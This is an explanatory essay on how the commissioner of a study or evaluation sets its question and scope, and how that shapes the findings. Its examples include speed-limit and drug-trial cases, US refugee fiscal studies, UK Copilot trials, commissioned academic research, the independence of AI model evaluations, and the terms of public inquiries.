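# Who sets the question a commissioned study or evaluation answers, and how scope shapes its findings

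## What a commissioned study is and who controls each part of it

A commissioned study is a piece of research, an evaluation or an audit that one party asks for and another carries out. Governments commission studies of their own policies, drug companies commission trials, firms hire auditors, and AI companies invite outside organisations to test their models before release. Somebody has to decide what the work is about before anyone gathers evidence, and that decision limits what the evidence can show. Researchers who measure only whether a medicine lowers blood pressure will not learn whether patients live longer, however well they run the trial.

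The commissioner is the person or body that asks for the study and usually pays for it. The evaluator is whoever carries it out. The terms of reference are the written statement of what the study should answer and what it may look at. They set most of its scope, meaning the objects, outcomes, period, evidence and conditions that the study covers or leaves out.

"Evaluation" and "audit" overlap in everyday use. An evaluator measures something, such as what a policy achieved or what an AI model can do. An auditor checks a claim or a practice against existing criteria and often states how confident readers can be in it.

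### From a pending decision to a citation

In an invented example, a transport department has lowered the speed limit to 20 miles an hour in one town, and ministers must soon decide whether to extend the limit to the whole country. Officials write terms of reference that ask how far average speeds fell on the roads with the new limit. They invite bids and pick a research firm. The firm designs the study, including exactly what to estimate and what to compare it with, then measures speeds and reports that they fell by two miles an hour. The department clears the report for publication. A newspaper announces that 20 mph limits work, and the next researcher to write on the subject cites the study.

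Real evaluations follow much the same path. The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), the guidance departments use to evaluate their own policies, covers scoping, design, choice of methods, fieldwork, publication and use, in that order. The questions come early because they help define the evaluation's scope, along with an account of how officials expect the policy to work.

Commissioning is less orderly in practice. For *How does the commissioning process inhibit the uptake of complexity-appropriate evaluation?*, Cox interviewed nine people who commission evaluations and ten who bid for them, mainly for the UK environment department, in the summer of 2018. Many said that officials often arranged evaluation as an afterthought, once they had designed the policy and sometimes after delivery had begun. By then, evaluators may have to choose a method that fits the available data. For example,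 if a transport department calls in researchers after new road signs go up, they can no longer measure speeds from before the change.

Officials who ask ministers, delivery staff and residents what they would like to know will get a long list of questions. Few evaluations can answer them all, according to UK Government guidance. Time and money are limited, and the available methods can't answer some questions, so officials have to narrow the list. The guidance recommends around six or seven high-level questions, with more detailed ones underneath. AI testers face similar limits. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has summarised advice on this from the French institute INESIA. It tells evaluators with limited time, computing power, access and expertise to work out first which decision their results will inform.

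A wider scope isn't always better, either. Some of Cox's interviewees complained of evaluations overloaded with disparate questions because every stakeholder had added one without anyone increasing the budget. Such a study can leave most of its questions unsettled.

### Five powers behind the word "independent"

A study can be independent in some respects and not in others, because independence involves at least five powers that different people can hold. The right-hand column of the table shows the usual arrangement in a British government evaluation, according to the official guidance and Cox's interviews.

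| Power | What the holder decides | Usual holder in a UK government evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | What the study must answer and what falls outside it | The department, after consulting others |
| Paying | How much work is possible, and whether more will follow | The department, sometimes through a separate internal funder |
| Choosing the evaluator | Who does the work | A project manager and at least two other assessors |
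| Choosing the method | How the evaluator will answer the question | The department and the winning bidder, in varying shares |
| Controlling publication | What comes out, when and in what form | The department, with ministerial clearance |

The assessors who choose the evaluator may include members of the team that designed or delivers the policy under study. Under UK Government guidance, the policy team should also formally own the evaluation. This is reasonable, because money spent on an evaluation is wasted if decision-makers ignore it. But it means the people with most at stake can influence both the question and the choice of who answers it.

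Control over method is the hardest to assign. Commissioners in Cox's interviews usually named a preferred method in the tender, in some cases because a funder had approved the budget with that method in mind. Bidders then guessed how far they could depart from it. Assessors scored the bids on quality and price together, and interviewees mentioned tenders in which price carried more than 30% or 50% of the marks. The bid with the highest total score determines the method, which may not be anybody's first choice. So whoever pays for the study also influences its method, even when no one pressures the evaluator. These are the views of 19 people dealing mostly with one department, and other commissioners may work differently.

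Under the British rules, departments should by default publish all their social research within 12 weeks of agreeing the final output. Ministers still have to clear it, and press offices also have input. The guidance advises officials to get ministers' offices to agree the publication plan at the outset, so that nobody suspects the decision to publish depended on the findings.

An evaluator can have complete control over one part of a study and none over another. Suppose the transport department asks its research firm how much speeds fell, lets it use any method and promises to publish the full report. The firm sets up roadside radar, buys satellite-navigation data, finds six similar towns for comparison and pays a rival to check the analysis. Its estimate is excellent, but it has learned nothing about injuries or about drivers who switched to side streets outside the zone. The firm's researchers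 may believe ministers should focus on injuries, and they can say so or decline to bid, but the department is paying for an answer about speed.

### Narrow questions, misconduct and the "type III error"

Critics of a study easily confuse a narrow question with other faults, such as fabrication, suppression or honest error. It would be fabrication if the firm had made up its radar readings, suppression if the department had withheld an unwelcome report, and honest error if the radar gun had been badly calibrated. None of these happened in the invented case. The readings are real, the arithmetic is right and anyone can download the report.

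That makes the effect of the question hard to detect with the usual checks. A second team that repeats the study will get the same result because it will ask the same question. To find what is missing, someone has to compare the terms of reference with the decision the study is meant to inform.

When a study's scope changes partway through, it can be hard to tell a legitimate change from suppression. Under UK Government guidance, evaluation questions are expected to change as data problems and early findings emerge, and the changes require a clear audit trail. Officials who drop a question about injuries because they can't obtain hospital records are doing ordinary project management, but if they drop it the week after the first injury figures disappoint a minister, they have suppressed a finding.

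Statistics textbooks describe two errors in testing a hypothesis: seeing an effect that is not there (type I) and missing one that is (type II). Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, added a third, which he defined as "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". Most people now call this a type III error, though some statisticians have used the label for other mistakes, such as getting the direction of a real difference wrong.

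In one of Kimball's examples, an engineer brought a statistician a list of 19 particle sizes and asked for the mean and variance of the whole distribution, explaining that his equipment could not detect anything smaller than the last size. The statistician was busy and handed him a paper on estimating a distribution when part of it cannot be observed. The paper was sound, but it applied to a sample of particles, and the 19 figures were fixed diameters. The engineer had let particles settle in liquid and recorded the percentage larger than each diameter. Those percentages were his data, and they required a different technique. He discovered the mistake only because one of his calculations fell far outside the range of a printed table. In another example, a researcher asked by telephone how to compare two correlations and received a correct method for independent correlations, but his two shared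 a variable.

Kimball blamed such errors on poor communication, and held the statistician responsible for much of it. Nobody in his stories gains from the mistake. *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* adds that statisticians also drift towards a question with convenient mathematics and away from the one the researcher needs answered. The statistician John Tukey, quoted in Significance's *Deluded data science*, preferred an approximate answer to the right question over an exact answer to the wrong one.

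These accounts assume that everybody involved wants the right question and misses it by accident, but a commissioner may have reasons to prefer a narrower one. Which question is right also depends on who is asking. If the transport department doubted only whether drivers would obey the new signs, then its study answered the right question for the department. Ministers or a newspaper would make a type III error if they took the same figure as proof that the limit saves lives.

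### The same powers in AI testing

AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build and train AI models, the programs behind chatbots and similar products. A developer releases its models in versions and may change a model or its safeguards after release, so the version tested is part of a study's scope. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a finding should apply only to the stated version, uses and conditions, and that evaluators should look again when the developer issues an update. On that view, a good result for one version does not extend to the company as a whole or to its next model with a similar name.

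Most leading developers describe their safety tests in a public document called a system card or model report. The developer writes it and chooses what to include. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological misuse. Each report contained useful details that the other two left out.

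A third-party evaluation is a test or review of a model or company by an outside organisation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), an industry body's account of practice among its member developers, lists three purposes. Outsiders may check the developer's own tests, test the model by different methods, or provide expertise that the developer lacks. An outsider who checks the developer's tests works within the developer's framework, while one who tests the model independently, as the research organisations METR and Apollo Research do, can choose the method. In either case, the developer decides when to bring the outsider in and how deep the engagement goes.

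Kalkar and colleagues go further, saying that the leading developers largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. This list matches four of the five powers almost word for word. Kalkar and colleagues work at evaluation organisations and are arguing for reform, so they have an interest in the answer. Still, the developers' own industry body describes the timing and depth of outside testing in a way that is consistent with this account.

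An organization can take part in an evaluation without controlling it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which several governments' AI safety institutes tested AI agents together. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the records show no instance of Kenya running a model itself. The paper distinguishes the authority to set an evaluation's rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score it, from the authority to contribute tasks within rules set by others. It also examines who controls the computing power, data, funding and model access. Across twelve African evaluation projects, teams that designed their own evaluation without controlling those resources never had more than partial independence.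 This finding comes from coding published documents on a small number of projects, so it is better evidence that the pattern exists than of how common it is.

AI testing differs most from the speed-limit study in who has access. A resident who disliked the transport department's question could measure speeds with a radar gun, or request the injury figures, and publish a rival report. Nobody outside the developer can do that with an unreleased model. An evaluator usually gets access under an agreement with the developer that sets out what it may examine and how it must handle what it learns. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) acknowledges that such terms protect security and trade secrets, but warns that overly restrictive ones could stop evaluators from following up a finding that no one expected when the agreement was signed.

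## What a question fixes before any data are collected

Before anyone can answer "Does the 20 mph limit work?" with a number, someone has to settle at least six things, each of which has more than one sensible answer. The table uses the invented transport department from the previous section as its example.

| Part of the question | The department's choice | Another reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
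| Population | Roads inside the new zone | All roads in the town, including side streets drivers switch to |
| Comparator | Similar towns that kept the old limit | The same town with speed cameras instead |
| Outcome | Average speed | Deaths and serious injuries |
| Time span | The first year | Five years |
| Threshold for "yes" | Any measurable fall | A fall large enough to repay the cost of the signs |
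| Taken for granted | Slower traffic is worth having | Longer journeys might outweigh the benefit |

The comparator is what a study compares a treatment or programme with. It matters because an effect is always a difference between two situations. A drug that looks impressive compared with a placebo can look mediocre compared with the best existing treatment.

Commissioners often don't say how large a change would count as success. A two-mile-an-hour fall in speed is a success if the department wanted any fall, but a failure if it wanted a fall of five. If nobody names a figure in advance, both sides can say the result supports them.

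A question's assumptions are the hardest part of it to notice, because its wording implies them without stating them. If the department asks how to extend the limit to other towns most cheaply, researchers can answer well without ever giving a reason not to extend it.

Terms of reference rarely specify all six parts. If the commissioner asks only whether the limit "works", the evaluator has to decide the rest, and so gains some of the power over the question that the commissioner seemed to hold.

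### From the question to the number

Statisticians call the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate its estimand. In *What Is Your Estimand?*, Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021) argue that every quantitative study in social science should state its estimand, in terms that make sense outside any statistical model. They complain that researchers take great care over how to estimate something and much less over what they are estimating.

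In one approach, researchers work in three steps. They first state a theoretical estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if anyone could observe it. They then state an empirical estimand, a quantity they can learn from observable data, and the assumptions that link the two. They choose an estimation method only after that.

In the speed-limit study, the theoretical estimand is the difference between average speed in the zone last year and what it would have been last year under the old limit. Nobody can observe the second half of that. The researchers therefore use the change in the zone minus the change in similar towns, on the assumption that speeds in all the towns would otherwise have moved together. If average speed fell from 27.0 to 24.5 mph in the zone and from 27.0 to 26.5 mph elsewhere, the arithmetic is:

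(24.5 − 27.0) − (26.5 − 27.0) = −2.0 mph

A study moves from a question to an estimand, then to a method, and then to a number. Most arguments about a study concern the last two steps. A critic might say that the comparison towns were badly chosen, or that the radar missed motorcycles. The first step, from question to estimand, gets less scrutiny even though it determines what the other two are meant to estimate.

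Drug regulators have made this link a formal requirement. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes common technical standards for medicines regulators and drug companies. Its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) describes an estimand by five attributes: the treatment, the patients, the variable measured for each patient, the summary used to compare groups, and the handling of "intercurrent events". These are events after treatment starts that make the result harder to interpret, such as a patient stopping the drug or switching to another.

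An invented trial shows why how to handle such events should be decided in advance. A hundred patients receive a new blood-pressure drug. Sixty keep taking it, and their pressure falls by 10 points. The other forty stop because of side effects, and their pressure ends where it began. Pressure in the comparison group does not change.

The question "How well does the drug work?" can be answered in at least three ways. Averaged over everyone who received a prescription, the drug lowers blood pressure by 6 points. If everyone had kept taking it, and the forty who stopped had responded like the sixty who continued, it would have lowered blood pressure by 10 points. A third analyst might count as a success only a patient who stays on the drug and improves, and report a 60% success rate. A health service deciding whether to prescribe the drug widely probably wants the 6-point estimate. For a patient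 who has taken it for a month without trouble, the 10-point estimate is more relevant.

The question should be settled before the statistical method is chosen. GMP Compliance's *New ICH E9 Addendum reaches Step 2b of the ICH Process*, a trade report on the draft, passes on the warning that the choice of method (the estimator) should not determine the estimand and therefore the scientific question. That happens easily. An analyst who drops patients once they stop the drug, because their later data are messy, has moved from the first question towards the second without telling anyone. The framework has not ended the difficulty. *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025, six years after the ICH adopted the framework, still lists topics in it that need clarification.

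### What refugees cost the United States

In January 2017 President Trump ordered a report on the long-term costs of the US refugee programme to federal, state and local government, and in March he ordered it again with different wording. The Trump administration's *Memorandum on Implementing Immediate Heightened Screening and Vetting of Applications for Visas* (2017) gave the Secretary of State 180 days to produce the report, told him to consult the health department and others, and added a request for "recommendations about how to curtail those costs".

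The request assumes that the costs are worth cutting and does not mention taxes. Staff at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) counted taxes anyway. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours more immigration, their July 2017 draft estimated that refugees and asylees (people granted asylum after reaching the country) paid $269 billion in taxes between 2005 and 2014 and received $206 billion in benefits and services. That left governments $63 billion better off. VICE News obtained an excerpt of the draft with the same revenue and net figures.

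The White House did not release the draft. The Migration Policy Institute, citing The New York Times, reports that officials opposed to resettlement rejected it because it did not support their argument that refugees are a fiscal burden. The version the department submitted considered only costs, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump Administration Manipulates Study on Economic Benefits of Refugees in US*. That version put costs at $3,300 per refugee per year for major HHS programmes.

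Leaving out taxes was the obvious change, but the phrase "major HHS programmes" also narrowed which costs were counted. HHS runs the big public health insurance schemes, Medicaid and Medicare. It does not pay for state schools, food stamps or Social Security pensions, so the costs-only figures left those out. The costs that remained came to about $97 billion over the ten years, less than half the spending in the draft.

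This changed how refugees compared with everybody else. On HHS programmes alone, a refugee cost about $3,300 a year and the average US resident about $2,500. On all the spending in the draft, refugees received less per head than the average resident. The main reason is age: 81% of refugees and asylees were between 18 and 64, against 63% of the population, so relatively few were in school or drawing a pension. The HHS comparison also reversed when refugees' spouses and children were included and only federal money was counted. The annual cost was then $2,107 per person, slightly below the national average of $2,186.

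If the press accounts are right, officials withheld a finding because they disliked it, which is suppression in the sense used earlier. The $3,300 figure is open to a separate complaint. Nobody has shown it to be false, and an official could reply that the President asked for costs.

That reply is partly right. A budget officer setting aside money for refugees' medical care needs to know gross spending, not the taxes refugees pay elsewhere. But gross spending can't show whether a group is a burden on public finances, because it is above zero for any group that uses public services. Once someone had decided to count only costs, the only possible result was that refugees cost money. In a later study for the same department, *The Fiscal Impact of Refugees and Asylees*, Ghertner, Macartney and Dost (2024) argue that measuring actual long-term fiscal cost requires counting both what governments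 spend on refugees and what refugees pay in.

Their study covers 2005 to 2019 and counts both sides. Its results still depend on the other parts of the question.

| Who is counted | Period | Level of government | Net effect ($ billion, 2019 prices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refugees and asylees | 2005–2019 | All | +123.8 |
| Refugees and asylees | 2005–2019 | State and local | +92.3 |
| With spouses and children | 2005–2019 | All | +16.0 |
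| With spouses and children | 2005–2019 | Federal | +37.5 |
| With spouses and children | 2005–2019 | State and local | −21.4 |
| With spouses and children | 2010–2014 | All | −11.2 |

Schooling explains most of the drop when families are included. It cost $41 billion for refugees and asylees alone and $196 billion with their families. Many of the children were born in the United States. Including them seems fair, since most would not be in the country if their parents had not come. But Ghertner and colleagues could not identify these children in the data once they grew up, so the family figures include the cost of educating them but leave out the taxes they pay as adults. The negative result for 2010 to 2014 reflects the aftermath of a recession, when benefit spending rose and Congress temporarily cut payroll taxes.

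The study also shows the gap between a theoretical and an empirical estimand. Its survey had no question about whether people came as refugees, so the researchers looked up each immigrant's country of birth and year of arrival. They counted the person as a refugee or asylee if those groups outnumbered other arrivals from that country in that year. The figures therefore describe people whose country and year of arrival were mostly refugee or asylee. This group is probably close to the population of interest, but that is an assumption, and the method counts some other immigrants as refugees or asylees and misses some who were.

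Counting taxes does not settle every decision about refugees, such as how many to admit. In 2017, the administration lowered the admissions ceiling from 110,000 to 45,000. A ceiling affects newcomers, but both HHS studies mostly describe people who had been in the country for years. In the 2024 study, 34% of people with less than five years' residence were in poverty, compared with 14% of those with ten or more.

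Researchers who follow refugees forward in time get different answers again. LEO, an economics research centre at the University of Notre Dame, reports that refugees are cost-neutral by their tenth year and that over 20 years they pay $21,195 more in taxes than they receive. *The Fiscal Impact of Refugee Resettlement*, from the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that wants less immigration, estimates a lifetime cost of $60,000 per refugee, with future sums converted to their value today. The lifetime estimate includes retirement, when most people receive more than they pay in, while the 20-year estimate may leave it out. They also use different methods, so the time span can't explain the whole gap.

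Ghertner and colleagues point out that the United States admits refugees for humanitarian reasons. Someone who would admit the same number even if each one cost $60,000 doesn't need any of these figures.

### Charging immigrants for defence

The refugee studies left out "public goods", services such as national defence that everyone shares and that cost about the same however many people they protect. A panel of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and policy, reported results both with and without public goods in *The Economic and Fiscal Consequences of Immigration* (2017, first released in 2016).

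The panel's figures for 2013 covered 55.5 million people, both immigrants and their dependent children, who paid an average of $10,887 each in taxes. To find how far this fell short of what each person cost, the panel had to decide who should pay for the armed forces and the interest on the national debt.

One option is average cost: divide the bill equally among all residents. Spending per person in the immigrant group then comes to $15,908.

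($15,908 − $10,887) × 55.5 million = $5,021 × 55.5 million ≈ $279 billion

The other is marginal cost, which charges immigrants only for the spending their presence adds. The panel assumed that an extra resident adds nothing to the cost of public goods, which lowers the spending figure to $11,669 per person.

($11,669 − $10,887) × 55.5 million = $782 × 55.5 million ≈ $43 billion

The two estimates cover the same people, year and taxes, but the shortfall at average cost is more than six times the shortfall at marginal cost. The immigrant group made up 17.6% of the population and accounted for 22.4% of the total deficit at average cost, but under 4% at marginal cost. For the federal government alone, switching from average to marginal cost turns a deficit into a surplus, as receipts for each dollar spent on the group rise from 73 cents to $1.16.

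Under marginal cost, the panel assigned the cost of public goods to everyone except immigrants, which raised the shortfall for Americans with two US-born parents from $856 billion to $1,036 billion. The sums are large because public goods took nearly a third of federal spending, including $617 billion for defence and $417 billion in interest. Other assumptions mattered far less. If immigrants pay 20% less in sales taxes because they send money home, their shortfall under average cost rises only from $279 billion to about $299 billion.

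According to the National Academies panel, the right figure depends on the question. Marginal cost suits a question about a small change in numbers, because one more immigrant doesn't require another aircraft carrier. The panel considers the assumption of zero extra cost less tenable for large arrivals over many years. That makes it awkward to apply to 55.5 million people at once, since a country with a sixth fewer residents might well choose a smaller army. Average cost can overstate the cost of a recent arrival, because it includes interest on debts that the government ran up before she came. It suits a question about fair shares better than one about what would happen if fewer people came.

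The panel's results also depended on whom it compared immigrants with. Between 1994 and 2013, the average adult immigrant, with dependants' costs included, contributed $3,249 a year less to public finances than the average adult with two US-born parents. Adjusting for age, sex and year widened the gap to $3,929, because immigrants were more often of working age, which had raised their average contribution. Once the panel also compared people with the same education, ethnicity and number of dependants, the gap shrank to $104, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A politician could accurately quote either the $3,249 or the $104 gap, but the first describes the immigrants the country actually has, while the second comes closer to measuring whether being an immigrant makes any difference in itself.

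The panel published eight versions of the 2013 calculation side by side, so readers can find the one closest to their own question. If a ministry had commissioned only the average-cost version or only the marginal-cost version, it would have received an equally careful estimate but no indication that the other version existed.

### Minutes saved and work done

Two British evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Excel and Outlook, appeared within months of each other in 2025. Both covered trials from October to December 2024, when Copilot was much weaker than the assistants now on sale.

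The Government Digital Service, which supports technology across departments, ran a trial of Copilot with 20,000 staff and asked them how much time it saved. They reported an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 licences in its own trial. Its staff also reported saving time, but the department found no robust evidence that this raised productivity.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different stages of the outcome. The 26 minutes belong to the first stage, the time a user believes Copilot saved her, and productivity belongs to the last. The user may be wrong about the saving, since she has to guess how long the task would have taken without Copilot. If she did save the time, she may spend it on useful work or in another meeting. Even if she spends it on useful work, her department may not produce more as a result.

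The business department's trial included some evidence on the middle of the chain, from observing people do set tasks with and without Copilot. Copilot users summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better than non-users, although the time saved on emails was tiny. They were slower and less accurate at data analysis in Excel, even though participants who kept diaries had reported saving time on that kind of work. This is a reason to treat self-reported savings as an upper estimate for some tasks, but a handful of observed tasks is too few to correct the figures for 20,000 people.

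The productivity finding needs just as much care, because productivity was not a main aim of the evaluation and the department collected little data on it. A study with little data will usually find no robust evidence of a gain even if there was one. It would therefore overstate the results to say that the first trial showed Copilot saves 26 minutes a day, or that the second showed it does not raise productivity.

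### Why accuracy is not enough

The three cases support an argument that is easier to assess one step at a time:

1. Once someone has settled all the parts of a question, it picks out one estimand.
2. The same people and records can supply several estimands with different true values.
3. Two studies can therefore both be correct and report different numbers, even numbers with opposite signs.
4. A decision depends on some of these quantities and not on others.
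5. A check on accuracy compares a study's number with the study's own estimand.
6. Passing that check therefore cannot show that the study informs the decision.

The National Academies scenarios are the best evidence for the second and third steps, because one panel produced all of them from one set of data. The Copilot trials are weaker evidence, since they differed in their participants and methods as well as in what they measured.

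People are most likely to disagree about Step 4. Ministers seldom let one number decide anything, and two ministers may want different numbers for the same choice, for example if one cares about the federal budget and the other about the states that pay for schools. This makes the argument harder to apply but doesn't defeat it, because many quantities can still be irrelevant when several are relevant.

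Good reviewers do ask whether a study is relevant, and somebody might raise this as another objection to step 5. But relevance is a separate check that requires knowing the decision as well as the data.

Even a perfectly chosen question is no use if its answer is badly measured. If most of the 26 minutes turned out not to be real, for example, there would be no need to debate what staff did with them.

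### Telling a limit from a distortion

Every study leaves things out, if only for lack of time and money. In statistics, a method is biased if it tends to overestimate or tends to underestimate the quantity it is meant to estimate. Leaving injuries out of a study of average speeds does not make it biased in that sense. A commissioner accused of bias for that omission can fairly say that the study did what it was supposed to do.

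So an omission alone proves very little. A more useful test is whether the decision would change if the study had included the missing part. To apply it, someone has to name the decision, say what result would change it, and estimate a rough range for whatever the study left out. The omission is only a limit if no plausible value in that range would change the decision. Otherwise, the study could mislead anyone who relies on it for that decision.

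The rough range need not come from another full study. Suppose, using invented prices, that a Copilot licence costs £20 a month and an hour of a civil servant's time is worth £25. The licence pays for itself if it yields 48 minutes of extra useful work a month. Staff who report saving 26 minutes a day would report a total of 520 minutes over 20 working days. More than nine-tenths of that time could be imagined or spent idle before the purchase lost money, as long as Copilot's mistakes cost nothing to fix. A department deciding only whether to renew its licences could reasonably do without a productivity study, though it would want to know about the mistakes.

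Suppose a minister uses the same figure to plan staff cuts. Twenty-six minutes is about 6% of a civil servant's day of seven hours and 24 minutes, so he proposes to employ 6% fewer people. His plan works only if nearly every reported minute is real and turns into output. The evaluation's omission, which barely mattered for the licences, could make this plan fail.

Whether the refugee figures are adequate also depends on the decision. Adding taxes would not change how much HHS has to budget for refugees' health care. But it would change the answer for anyone who wanted lower admissions on the grounds that refugees drain public funds, since the draft, which counted taxes, found a net gain of $63 billion instead of a cost. The costs-only version fails the test badly for that purpose. The draft looks less secure if the decision concerns newcomers over their whole lives, because lifetime estimates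 disagree about whether the net effect is a gain or a cost.

The test has weaknesses. Sometimes nobody can put even a rough range on the missing part, and then the study may or may not be enough. A determined critic can always imagine an omission large enough to overturn a decision, so the range has to be plausible and the critic should have to defend it. Decision-makers also dislike naming a tipping point, because it commits them. It is best to get one before the results arrive, because a minister who picks it afterwards can choose one that the missing evidence would never have reached.

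## How governments set the question for research, inquiries and environmental reviews

Governments often write questions for other people to answer. A department that buys research writes a specification, a minister who sets up a public inquiry writes its terms of reference, and a US agency that reviews a project's environmental effects writes a statement of the project's purpose. All three documents limit what the answer can cover, but some leave more discretion than others to the people answering.

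### What academics say about government contracts

*Evaluation under contract* (2014) examined whether British government departments press researchers to produce politically useful results, and whether the researchers give in. Edward Page, a professor at the London School of Economics, and a class of his students published it as the LSE GV314 Group, named after their course. In autumn 2011 they collected 215 reports of research that government bodies had commissioned since 2005. They interviewed 22 researchers, then sent a questionnaire to 357 academics who had done such work. They received 204 replies (their abstract says 205), a response rate of 57%.

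The group considered each stage of a project in order. "Supportive" in the table means the academic described the final report as broadly supportive of the policy.

| Stage | What the academics reported | Share of reports that were supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to evaluate | 49% disagreed that government often risks research that might expose shortcomings; 31% agreed | Not measured |
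| Writing the questions | Government knew the precise questions it wanted (45%), both sides wrote them (26%), or government left them to the researchers (27%) | 50%, 57% and 23% respectively |
| Managing the work | 17% had too much contact with officials; 73% had about the right amount | 40% and 48% respectively |
| Drafting the report | 52% received requests for substantial changes; 46% did not | 52% of those who compromised; 46% of those who received no request |

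Only the second row shows a statistically significant link. About 10 of the 43 academics who wrote their own questions produced a supportive report, compared with 40 of the 80 whose questions came from government. Some respondents described how this worked. One team running an experiment could not compare the government's scheme with a realistic control group, and considered one of the resulting answers "not worth having". In another project, officials replaced all the case study sites with places more sympathetic to the policy.

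The survey does not prove that the wording of the questions caused the difference. Departments may leave the questions open when they are not strongly committed to a policy, and those policies may do worse. Academics given more freedom may also look for faults. If government control over the questions made reports more supportive, reports on jointly written questions should have been more critical, but they were the most supportive of all. Supportive reports may also be correct, and the LSE GV314 Group point out that only someone who thinks every government policy is bad would treat all praise as giving in to the government. A better test would be to have two teams evaluate the same policy under different specifications.

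Officials also tended to choose topics that exposed their departments' recent work to criticism. Of the 215 reports, 27% evaluated pilot projects and another 44% evaluated policies less than three years old. Only 22% dealt solely with how a policy could run better, without assessing whether it worked.

Researchers resisted most at the drafting stage. Of the 89 who answered a question about requests for changes, 5% made no changes, 20% made the changes as asked and 74% reached a compromise. Several said they accepted new wording only where the data allowed it. One official demanded a set of figures four days before the deadline because he thought they would make the programme look good, then wanted them taken out when they didn't. The researcher refused, the department's staff emailed and telephoned four or five times a day, and the figures were removed from the executive summary.

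The LSE GV314 Group conclude that this pressure from officials had little systematic effect on findings. That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because they recorded only whether the final report was supportive overall. If officials persuaded an academic to soften a damning draft into mild criticism, the report would still count as unsupportive. Officials also have more reason to ask for changes to a critical draft, which may explain why only about two of the 13 academics who simply made the changes officials asked for ended up with a supportive report.

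This evidence comes from academics' accounts of their own behaviour, and their reputations depend partly on appearing to resist pressure. It also leaves out the private consultants who do much of this work, because none of those the group first approached replied. The group coded 58% of consultants' reports as positive, compared with 52% of academics' and 62% of those by government's own researchers, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance. But Page, summarising the study, attributes academics' resistance partly to the harm their careers would suffer if they compromised their integrity, and a consultant has no university post to fall back on. He also credits the research managers inside departments, who stand between the academics and the officials responsible for the policy.

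There is a respectable case for letting the department write the question, because ministers, unlike academics, answer to voters for how they spend research money. A reader commenting on Page's summary complained that academics agree to the set questions and then pursue their own interests, producing reports that nobody in government can use. Page was relaxed about some of the pressure on researchers. He told Times Higher Education's *Government-commissioned researchers 'leaned on'* (2013) that the government was "trying it on", but that making a report less astringent was not necessarily bad.

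### How a tender narrows the method

A department can also narrow a study when it has no preferred result. Rules for buying research grew out of rules for buying physical goods, where suppliers compete to deliver a fixed number of items at the lowest price. *How does the commissioning process hinder the uptake of complexity-appropriate evaluation?* (Cox and Barbrook-Johnson, 2021), the journal version of the interviews with commissioners and bidders described earlier, traces what happens when officials buy evaluations as they would buy goods.

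Officials can write a tight specification, which names the method and the outputs, or an open one, which states what they need to know and invites ideas. A tight specification makes bids easy to compare but favours methods the officials already know. An open one may attract proposals so different that assessors cannot compare them, which interviewees called the "apples and pears" problem. If the competition fails, there may be no time to run another, so officials have a reason to be cautious.

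Bidders were cautious too, because the department usually kept its budget secret and the rules normally prevented them from talking to it before the competition. Assessors often judged value by the cost of each unit delivered. On that measure, a survey of 2,000 people scored better than a year spent working out with 20 people why a scheme failed. Once the contract was signed, the study was hard to redirect, because a large enough change to the contract could invalidate the original competition.

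These choices of method also shape the question. If the only acceptable method is to compare outcomes with and without the policy, the study will measure how much the policy changed but may never explain why it worked in one place and not another. Interviewees saw measuring a policy's impact in numbers as the top priority in evaluation, and several felt that case studies had fallen out of fashion.

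Academics in the LSE survey made the opposite complaint, that departments kept them from making a proper comparison. The LSE GV314 Group also cite research on health evaluations in which the commissioners' budgets and deadlines led to measures such as user satisfaction, which tend to make a policy look better. Both accounts may be accurate for their periods, since most of the academics had worked on contracts from before 2010, while Cox's interviewees spoke in 2018, after the National Audit Office had criticised government for weak evaluations. Cox and Barbrook-Johnson were looking for barriers to one family of methods and interviewed no procurement officials, who might have defended the rules as protection against favouritism. A count of outcomes may well be the right thing to commission when a minister is deciding whether to extend a scheme.

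### Who writes the terms of a public inquiry

A public inquiry investigates something that has caused serious public concern, such as a disaster or a failure by the state. Most major British inquiries now operate under the Inquiries Act 2005, which lets the chair compel witnesses and documents. The minister who sets up the inquiry also sets its terms of reference, after consulting the person who will chair it. The terms state what the inquiry is about, which facts it must determine and whether it should make recommendations. The panel has no power to act outside them. The minister can change the terms if the public interest requires it, after consulting the chair again. The minister can also refuse to pay for work that goes beyond them.

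McKee (2025) explains in *The government must explain and defend its grooming gang inquiry decisions* that ministers decide whether to hold an inquiry, what it investigates, who leads it and what powers it has, and that the law does not require them to consult victims about its design. The chair then runs the inquiry independently. The department under suspicion may have written the question, but it cannot tell the chair what to conclude.

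### Hutton and Butler

Two British reports from 2004 show how much an inquiry's findings can depend on its terms of reference. In September 2002, Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which included a claim that Iraq could deploy some of them within 45 minutes. After the invasion, a BBC reporter said on air that the government had "sexed up" the dossier and probably knew the 45-minute claim was wrong. His source was David Kelly, a government weapons expert, who was found dead in July 2003 soon after his name became public.

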